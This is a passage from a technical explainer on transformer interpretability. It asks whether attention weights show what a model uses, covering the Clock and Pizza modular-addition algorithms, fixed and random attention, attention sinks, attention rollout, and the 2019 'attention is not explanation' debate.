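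In the third row, both matrices are uniform, but the output still depends on order because of the skew towards the start that Chowdhury described in untrained models. Without a mask, a second uniform layer would add nothing unless there were an MLP between the two layers. Current models also rescale the residual stream before attention, which can invalidate the argument too, because the scaling factor can depend on which token is at which position.

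The fourth row is the most general escape. For each cell $j$, the earlier MLP has a hidden unit that computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(s_j + [\text{position} = j] - 1\big)$$

where $s_j$ is the cell's state, the bracket is 1 at position $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The unit gives 1 only at position $j$, and only if that cell is alive. If the MLP writes each unit's result into a separate coordinate, averaging shrinks the states but never mixes them. A later MLP can then read the entire ring at every position and apply any rule, given enough width.

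The width the MLP needs depends on the rule. Five of Rule 110's eight neighbourhoods produce a live cell, so five hidden units per position, one for each of these neighbourhoods, are enough. That makes 80 units for 16 cells. An arbitrary rule on 16 cells could need an entry for each of the 65,536 possible states. The general-purpose MLP in the proofs by Liu and colleagues grows the same way, with one unit for each possible input.

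The residual stream also needs a coordinate for every cell. That is feasible for a 16 by 16 grid, which needs 256 coordinates, but much less feasible for text. Even with a compact code of 16 bits per token, a passage of 1,000 tokens would need 16,000 coordinates, compared with 512 in the original transformer.

In a standard transformer, every layer after the first has an MLP before it. A uniform attention matrix in the second layer or higher therefore can't prove that a model has failed to learn a local rule. A solution with uniform attention exists, but training may rarely find it. In the linear-map task that Baherwani and colleagues studied, heads stopped being uniform when the model learned a row.

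### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so the average of their vectors can be enough to determine the answer. A one-layer model with uniform attention would fail at modular subtraction, because 3 − 1 and 1 − 3 produce the same average but have different answers, 2 and 10.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, with the same weight on both numbers for every input. Both kinds could learn the task perfectly. They often arranged the numbers around circles, with each number $a$ at

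$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where the whole number $k$ differs from circle to circle.

#### Two ways to add

Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a model with ordinary attention that adds the two angles, an algorithm now known as Clock. Adding angles requires multiplication:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

Ordinary attention can multiply, because it computes both the weights and the value vectors from the input and then multiplies them. Constant attention can only add vectors. Zhong and colleagues argue that models with constant attention use a different algorithm, which they call Pizza. It starts from the average of the two vectors:

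$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The average lies on a line at half the angle of the answer. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. Their vectors are (0.87, 0.50) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.43, 0.75), which points at 60°. Doubling that angle gives 120°, the angle for 4.

The sum 8 + 8 also gives 4, but its average points at 240°, exactly opposite 60°. Doubling still works, since 480° is the same direction as 120°. The MLP must therefore treat opposite directions alike, which absolute values can do. If the average is $(x, y)$, one approximate way to double its angle is to compute

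$$\Big(|x| - |y|,\ \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)$$

For 1 and 3, this gives (−0.32, 0.61), which points at 117°, closer to 4 than to any other hour.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The average is (0, 0) both for 1 and 7, which sum to 8, and for 2 and 8, which sum to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have averages so close to (0, 0) that small errors can change the answer. Models compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. In one model with constant attention, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and six circles together gave 100%.

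#### Telling the algorithms apart

The two algorithms predict different output scores for a possible answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

If the model uses the Pizza algorithm, it should be less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

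A second test relies on an average treating its inputs symmetrically. Under Pizza, a small change to either number's vector should therefore affect the scores in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the model with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. The team then trained models that mixed the two kinds of attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the models switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider models switched at a higher share. Only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the team did not analyse the others in detail.

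Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles the angle in models with constant attention. Each neuron responds to a particular angle $\phi$ and affects the output at almost exactly $2\phi$. With angles spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

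They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also explained why the output scores of some Pizza models look more like Clock's. These models also use frequencies twice as high as each main one, which helps when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The scores alone therefore don't reliably distinguish the two algorithms.

#### The 2025 reanalysis

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that constant and trainable attention lead to the same algorithm. They start from earlier evidence that the input to most first-layer neurons is close to

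$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

If the two shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, this depends only on the vector sum $E_a + E_b$, which is what Pizza uses. The inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency then form a flat disc. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus. Clock would instead produce a circle at this stage.

They tested this on the two models that Zhong's group had released. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, and the points formed the same disc. They then trained 703 networks of each kind. With either form of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, as equal shifts predict. A statistical distance between the two sets of networks was 0.02 to 0.03, where zero would mean identical distributions. Both sets were 0.17 to 0.21 from networks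 that concatenated the two vectors and had no attention.

Their appendices also contain evidence that the two kinds of attention differ. The small differences between them are statistically significant. On the gradient test that Zhong's group devised, the distance between them is much larger, at about 0.78, although individual networks still overlap. With trainable attention, some neurons also contain a term that depends directly on $a + b$. Clock requires such a term, and constant attention can't produce it before the MLP. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret the term as a sign that attention acts as a weak source of nonlinearity.

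The reanalysis makes a strong case that models with trainable attention also rely mainly on the vector sum, so the original division into two separate algorithms was probably too sharp. The models are still not identical, because some of them also multiply a little. Neither account treats constant attention as a sign of failure, since models that have it solve the task perfectly. If the reanalysis is right, two models with different attention matrices can use largely the same algorithm.

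### Fixed attention in language models

Language is a harder test, because the position of the useful word changes from sentence to sentence. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, then standard models. They replaced each head's attention matrix with its average over many texts, so that it no longer depended on the input. They left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Scores fell by 8% on average.

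The results for the smaller RoBERTa show how much this varied. The last column is a control with no mixing between tokens. The first task's score is a correlation, and the others are accuracies or similar measures.

| Task | Original attention | Average matrices | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
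| Classifying the sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Part-of-speech tagging scored just as well with fixed attention, but it needs little context, since models scored 0.87 without any mixing between tokens. Paraphrase detection is also a poor test, because some models with fixed attention scored barely higher than they would have by always giving the more common answer. Finding names is more informative because it clearly needs information from other tokens, and fixed weights still provided nearly all of it. The score for judging grammar fell by a third, perhaps because the relevant words can be anywhere in the sentence.

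The average matrices were the same for every input, but they were not uniform. About 90% had a diagonal pattern, with each token attending mostly to itself or its neighbours, so they kept plenty of information about position. The experiment therefore shows how much these models relied on adapting attention to each input, not how well they would perform with equal weights. Models that originally performed better lost more performance, so the 8% figure may not hold for stronger models.

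Performance dropped more on predicting hidden words, the task the models were pretrained on, than on the six classification tasks. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models had become too specialised in this task to adapt. As evidence, they cite the much smaller drop for ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task. But ELECTRA was far worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall. Word prediction may simply depend more on attention that adapts to the input than classification does.

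Models trained with fixed attention from the start can adjust their other weights to it. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) found that language models with no mixing between tokens performed near chance on most language-understanding tasks. Models with fixed attention patterns did much better. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, they scored about 2% lower than models with a simplified form of attention that still varied with the input.

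*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) distinguishes two ways of freezing attention. One is used in MixiT, a model that mixes tokens with the same random matrix for every input, while training adjusts the MLPs and other parts. MixiT learned decimal addition perfectly with 2, 8 or 16 layers and did well at classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews. At language modelling, it came fairly close to a standard transformer. The paper attributes the remaining gap to trouble retrieving details from earlier in the text, because a fixed matrix cannot form an induction head.

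Unlike a uniform matrix, a random one gives different positions different weights. Several random heads therefore give an MLP several different weighted sums of the same tokens, which carry more information about their order. This may be why extra heads improved MixiT's accuracy on decimal addition and on matching a single type of bracket. They made no difference to its accuracy on Yelp sentiment, where the overall mix of words is probably enough.

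The study argues that MixiT can't learn retrieval because its mixing step is linear. On short inputs of fixed length, MLPs before and after the mixing step could in principle get around this limit by storing every token separately and looking up the answer, as in the Rule 110 construction. The width this requires grows quickly with vocabulary size and input length, so this solution is unlikely for ordinary text.

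The other model, Frozen-QK, keeps its random query and key weights throughout training, but its attention still depends on the input because the vectors those weights multiply change with it. It solved the retrieval task and came close to a standard transformer at language modelling. A two-layer version formed an induction circuit, and its attention matrices showed the expected pattern. It learned this pattern through its other weights, which produced vectors that the random query and key weights could match.

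## Why attention weights differ from what a head contributes

Even when a model learns its attention weights, its value vectors can offset or even reverse what those weights seem to show. If $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ combines a head's value and output matrices, its output at position $i$ is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if position $j$ had all the weight. A weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a transformed vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, which is over five times as long, although the first position would look nine times as important in a plot of the weights.

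Vector lengths can also make a head with diffuse attention selective. If four positions each have a weight of 0.25 and transformed vectors of lengths 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes a vector of length 2 and the others contribute vectors of length 0.025, so the head's output comes almost entirely from the first position. This kind of selection is less flexible than attention, because the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is the same for every position that attends to $j$.

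### Weighted lengths in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the weighted length $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ in every head of BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the unweighted lengths $\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$ was 22% of their mean, so for many tokens the weight is still a fair guide to the contribution. In one second-layer head, however, the unweighted lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

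Weights were most misleading for the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage. Clark's group found that these tokens receive very large weights, and suggested that a head attends to them when it has nothing useful to contribute. The weighted lengths support this, because the separators contributed little despite their large weights. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the larger weights on separators tended to multiply shorter vectors.

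BERT also tends to give common words shorter transformed vectors, which reduces their contribution to a head's output. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested weighted length against human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English word. In a translation model's best layer, choosing the source word with the largest attention weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%. Choosing the one with the largest weighted length reduced this to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. The two attention results are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 1.5 points, so the improvement is modest. The best layer was also the one with the largest weighted lengths, so a researcher could have found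 it without the annotations.

Weighted length ignores direction, though. The matched brackets in Wen's uniform-attention example each have a substantial weighted length, yet their contributions cancel out. A head could also add the same long vector on every input, which would carry no information about that input. Weighted length therefore measures a position's contribution to a head's output better than attention does, but it does not measure how much the prediction depends on that contribution.

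### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they tried to run language models on endless text with limited memory. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60, so the improvement depended on having tokens in those positions and very little on the original words.

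Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax function. A head must distribute a total weight of 1 even if its query matches nothing, and in a causal model every later position can attend to the first tokens. The softmax also explains why dropping those tokens harms the model so much. If the first token holds 90% of the weight and contributes almost nothing, removing it multiplies every other weight by ten, so a head that added very little to the residual stream then adds about ten times as much.

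Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average attention weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's key and value vectors were unusually short, but its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the token still received a high attention score.

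They then trained small models in which every head had an extra learned key with a value of zero. Weight on this key adds nothing to the output, so a head can use it solely to absorb surplus attention. About 73% of heads now had their sink on the extra key, none had it on the first token, and the loss was practically unchanged. Sinks almost disappeared in models whose attention weights did not have to sum to 1.

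*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force softmax attention to form a sink. In the task it analyzes, the model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer attention model puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token when it should output zero, that token's value must be close to zero. But then the model can't include the token in the average when the trigger arrives. A nearly perfect model must therefore put almost all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position.

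*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that behaves much like this. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks also stop repeated mixing from making the vectors at different positions too similar. If so, larger models and longer training contexts should produce more sinks, and the paper's measurements agree. The share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. Small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts had many.

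Their direct test of mixing is less convincing. Changing one word in Gemma's input affected other positions more when they removed the start token, but this may be because removing it damages the model. In small models they trained with a fixed start token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Models probably don't need a sink on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that they could suppress sinks without making language modelling worse. Together with the results for the extra key, this suggests that heads need some way to contribute little, and that attending to the first token is a convenient way to do so.

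#### How a sink misleads

Suppose a head that can see 100 positions puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token, 0.08 on a relevant word and 0.02 on all the others combined. The row's entropy is about 0.47 nats, or 10% of the maximum, so the head looks sharply focused on the first token. If the first token's transformed vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 5, the first token contributes 0.09, the relevant word 0.40 and the remaining 98 tokens combined at most 0.10. The head is mainly passing on the relevant word, but this would be hard to see in a plot of the attention weights.

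An idle head with 0.999 of its weight on the first token would have even lower entropy, so low entropy can't distinguish a head that has detected something from an idle one.

Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest would raise the relevant word's weight to 80%, but it would also magnify the idle head's remaining 0.001 of weight into what could look like a meaningful pattern. Weighted lengths avoid this problem because they keep the leftover contributions small.

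#### Gates and explicit sinks

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) divides the remedies into those that give heads an explicit alternative to a sink, such as a gate or a learned bias, and those that remove its cause, for example by changing softmax. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested many gates in models with 15 billion parameters. Their best gate multiplies each number in a head's result by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the current token:

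$$\text{output}_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_j A_{ij} v_j\Big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number.

| Gate | Average weight on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.03 |
| Separate factor for each number in each head's result | 4.8 | 5.76 |
| One factor per head | 7.3 | 5.79 |
| Same factors for all heads | 30.1 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the value vectors instead | 29.7 | 5.82 |
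| Learned factors that ignore the input | 36.4 | 5.92 |
| Factors that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1 | 5.90 |

Sinks nearly vanished only when the gate could shut down an individual head for an individual token. This fits the idea that a sink serves as an off switch for the head. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that the gate weakens the training gradients that pass through the sink's column.

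Gated models have cleaner attention matrices, but anyone interpreting them also has to look at the gate, because a head with a sharp attention pattern contributes little when its gating factors are close to zero. In the best version, these factors averaged only 0.116.

Explicit remedies for attention sinks don't always remove them either. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention, even though the model has a learned sink term. Punctuation can also act as a sink, but it often gathers information from the preceding text, so a researcher can't safely discard all the attention weight on it.

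### What a position holds in later layers

In the first layer, the vector at position $j$ represents token $j$ and its place in the sequence. In later layers, it also contains information that earlier heads have copied there. A tenth-layer head that attends to the word "bank" may be reading information about the word "river" from that position.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how a head's immediate inputs affect its output using gradients, which show how much a small change in one vector alters another. The results had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights in 90% of BERT's heads. This doesn't contradict the findings on vector length because, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out, a gradient doesn't account for the size of the input vector, and neither does an attention weight.

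Attention weights no longer matched contributions when Pascual and colleagues traced the heads' outputs back to the original words. BERT's early layers attend mostly to preceding positions and its later layers mostly to following ones. But by the later layers, the following positions already contain context from earlier words, so after the fourth layer the contributions of the original words on each side were much more even than the attention weights.

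Earlier layers also influence where later heads attend. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that sinks form two or three layers after a change in the residual stream, and that editing the residual stream can alter the sinks in later layers.

#### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace information back to the input using attention alone. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

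$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

In the earlier example of two uniform causal layers, rollout changes the three tokens' shares from 61%, 28% and 11% to 32%, 24% and 44%, because it assumes that the residual stream carries half of the information. In a real layer, the residual stream's portion could be much higher or lower.

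Rollout also assumes that all heads matter equally and that all transformed vectors have the same effect, and it leaves out the MLPs. Sinks can make its estimates badly wrong. If every position puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token in each of 12 layers, rollout keeps only 55% of the share from other tokens at each layer. After 12 layers, it attributes more than 99.9% of every position's content to the first token. But if the first token's value vectors were zero, that token would contribute nothing to any later position.

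### Different weights, same output

Even within one head, different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three positions have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (½, 0, ½) all give an output of 2, although the first set puts all the weight on the middle position, the second spreads it evenly and the third gives the middle position none.

Brunner and colleagues proved a general version in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020). As Pascual and colleagues summarise it, attention weights are not identifiable when the sequence is longer than the head's value vectors. A row over $n$ positions has $n$ weights. With value vectors of $d$ numbers, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d$ conditions, and keeping the sum at 1 imposes one more. This leaves at least

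$$n - d - 1$$

independent ways to change the row. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a row over 128 tokens has at least 63. Softmax weights are all positive, so small changes in these directions don't make any of them negative.

The model still computes one particular matrix, but some of that matrix's visible structure may have no effect on the output. Weighted lengths don't solve this problem, because they change along with the weights. Pascual and colleagues avoided it by using only sentences of up to 64 tokens. Clark's and Kobayashi's groups analysed passages that averaged 122 tokens.

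### Reading attention at the edge of chaos

These problems affect how to read a prominent claim about training models on cellular automata. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models, each on a single elementary automaton. Models trained on more complex automata generally learned reasoning puzzles and chess moves better afterwards, and the researchers used attention to help explain why.

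Each token in these models is a whole row of 100 cells, and a sequence covers 60 time steps. The attention matrix therefore shows which time steps a model attends to, but not which cells. The next row depends only on the current one, so a model that applied the rule would not need the earlier rows.

Zhang and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and layers and looked at the last ten rows before the target. Average attention to these rows correlated at 0.66 with the complexity of the automaton's output. Under Rule 168, which soon produces uniform rows, attention to all ten was low, which they took to mean that the model was not using previous states. Under Rule 179, which alternates between two patterns, the model attended to every other row. They concluded that models trained on complex data use previous states, while the others learn simpler solutions.

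The averages support a link between complexity and attention to recent rows, but they don't show whether the models use those rows. The Rule 168 model gives little weight to the last ten rows, which include the current one. Because the weights must sum to 1, most of its attention must be on older rows, but the averages can't show whether it uses any information from them.

One possible reason is an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the original GPT-2 put 56% of its attention in layers 4 to 11 on the first position, on 40-token inputs. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b$ to every query, so each score includes a term $b \cdot k_j$ that is the same for every position attending to $j$. This term was especially large for the first position. Erasing the first token's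 identity barely changed the sink, but replacing its position vector reduced the first position's share of attention to 2%.

Zhang's models may have formed weaker sinks or none, since they trained on short sequences with a very low learning rate, and both conditions make sinks less likely. But a difference in sink strength alone could make two models differ in their attention to recent rows, even if neither favours recent history. If one model puts 56% of its weight on the first row and another puts 20%, and both spread the rest evenly over the other 59 rows, the last ten rows receive about 7% in the first model and 14% in the second.

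Repetition is another possible explanation. When all rows are identical, only their positions distinguish them, so attention may spread out. Uniform attention would give each of the 60 rows 1.7%, which would also look consistently low. If the rows alternate between two patterns, a head that gives more weight to one pattern will attend to every other row, whether or not the model needs the information.

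The residual stream makes this reading even less certain, because it carries the current row directly to the MLPs, which could apply the rule without attention. As in the Rule 110 construction, this takes only a few hidden units per cell. Even eight per cell would require only 800, and each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072. If a model worked this way, its heads could attend almost anywhere as long as they contributed little. High attention to past rows would then be as poor a guide to whether the model uses them as low attention is.

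Averaging across heads can also hide a head that matters. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a head that put all its weight on the previous row would add only 0.7 percentage points to that row's average, even if the model relied on it completely. In later layers, a row's position also no longer holds information about that row alone. The model predicts the current row at the previous row's position, so a late head attending there might be reading information about the current row.

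A direct test would keep the current row fixed, replace the earlier rows with a different history and see whether the prediction changes. The new history should follow the same rule and lead to the same current row, because an impossible history could change the prediction for other reasons. Many automata allow this, because different rows can have the same successor. If the Rule 168 model's predictions changed, the model would be using the earlier rows despite its low attention to them. If the predictions of models trained on complex rules stayed the same, their attention to earlier rows would not be evidence that they use them.

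The test should score the edge cells separately. Zhang and colleagues describe the 100 cells as a random window cut from a longer simulation. If the full rows are wider than the window, each edge cell has a neighbour outside the model's input. Earlier rows can help predict that neighbour's state, so they would be useful for the two edge cells, especially under complex rules, even if the model simply applied the rule to the other 98.

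## Experiments that change the attention weights and watch the prediction

Other experiments keep the input fixed, change the attention weights and check whether the prediction changes. In 2019, such experiments started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

Most of the models in the dispute were not transformers but text classifiers with a single attention layer. A recurrent network, typically a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. The attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the predicted probability is

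$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ holds the final layer's weights and $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability. Each text has just one row of attention weights, and everything the final layer learns about the text passes through it.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such models on classifying film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence implies another. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

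They compared each text's attention weights with gradients and found weak agreement. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, and its average ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to arise because the recurrent network mixes information across words, so the vector at "was" can also carry information about "waste".

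They then shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the word vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the model had attended strongly to "waste", but shuffling changed its output by a median of only 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when one word held most of the weight.

Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost unchanged:

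$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, reached when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For question answering, the permitted change in the prediction was 0.05. The search often found weights close to the maximum divergence. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record strongly indicated the diagnosis.

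### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models attended to words and others to whole sentences.

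In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith removed an item by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. In their main recurrent model, which attended to sentences, removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision.

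They also removed items in descending order of attention until the decision flipped, then did the same in order of gradient. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the texts where the gradient order flipped the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In recurrent models that attended to individual words, the decision often survived until most of the words were gone. In models that did not combine information across words before attention, the decision flipped much earlier, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better.

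The test can underrate attention in two ways. If two sentences each reveal the topic and share the weight equally, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, even though attention correctly marked both. The gradient also shows whether an item supports the model's decision, while an attention weight can be large for evidence against it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that influential items may push towards other answers. Their conclusion that attention is a noisy guide to importance seems fair for these models.

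### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial search. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. An average film review in their data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so the search had 177 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the prediction.

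They proposed four tests for the yes-or-no tasks. Most results in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The "word-by-word" model is a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, then averages the results using the weights named in the column.

| Dataset | LSTM: learned / uniform weights | Word-by-word: uniform / own weights | Word-by-word: LSTM's weights | Word-by-word: adversary's weights |
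|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 / 0.706 | 0.404 / 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 / 0.899 | 0.873 / 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 / 0.879 | 0.863 / 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 / 0.822 | 0.812 / 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 / 0.960 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 / 0.934 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

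#### Uniform weights as a baseline

The first test keeps the attention weights uniform during training. This lowered the score by less than one point on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

If a plain average of the word vectors is enough for a task, almost any attention weights will give the right answer. Shuffling the weights will then leave most predictions unchanged, whether or not attention is informative on tasks that need it. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, this result is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favour either.

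Training a model with uniform attention weights can show that it doesn't need learned attention, but not that a model trained with learned attention ignores it. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tested uniform weights both during and after training. On IMDB reviews, they lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the model trained with them and by 6.3 points when they replaced learned weights after training. The model trained with learned attention did depend on it, although the task didn't require it.

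On tasks with two texts, Vashishth and colleagues found far larger drops, between 27 and 50 points even when the models were trained with uniform weights. They took this as evidence that attention is interpretable on such tasks, but their model design offers a simpler explanation. As they describe it, the final layer receives only a weighted average of the first text, and the second text affects the result only through the weights. Uniform weights therefore hide the second text completely. On a task with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing would give. This drop shows that the model needed attention to use the second text, but not that the words with the largest weights mattered most.

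#### Seeds, guides and trained adversaries

The second test measured how much attention weights varied between eight models that differed only in their random seeds. The weights were fairly stable on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable.

The third test uses the LSTM's attention weights in the word-by-word model. On all four datasets, that model performed better with these weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights clearly contain useful information about which words matter. This does not prove that the LSTM used the words in the same way. An LSTM reads the whole text before it assigns weights, so it could compute a prediction first and then give more weight to words that fit it. Such weights would also help the simpler model.

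In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models as adversaries. Each had to imitate the base model's predictions on every text while moving its attention away from the base model's:

$$\mathcal{L} = |\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b| - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the base model, KL is another measure of how much two sets of attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference.

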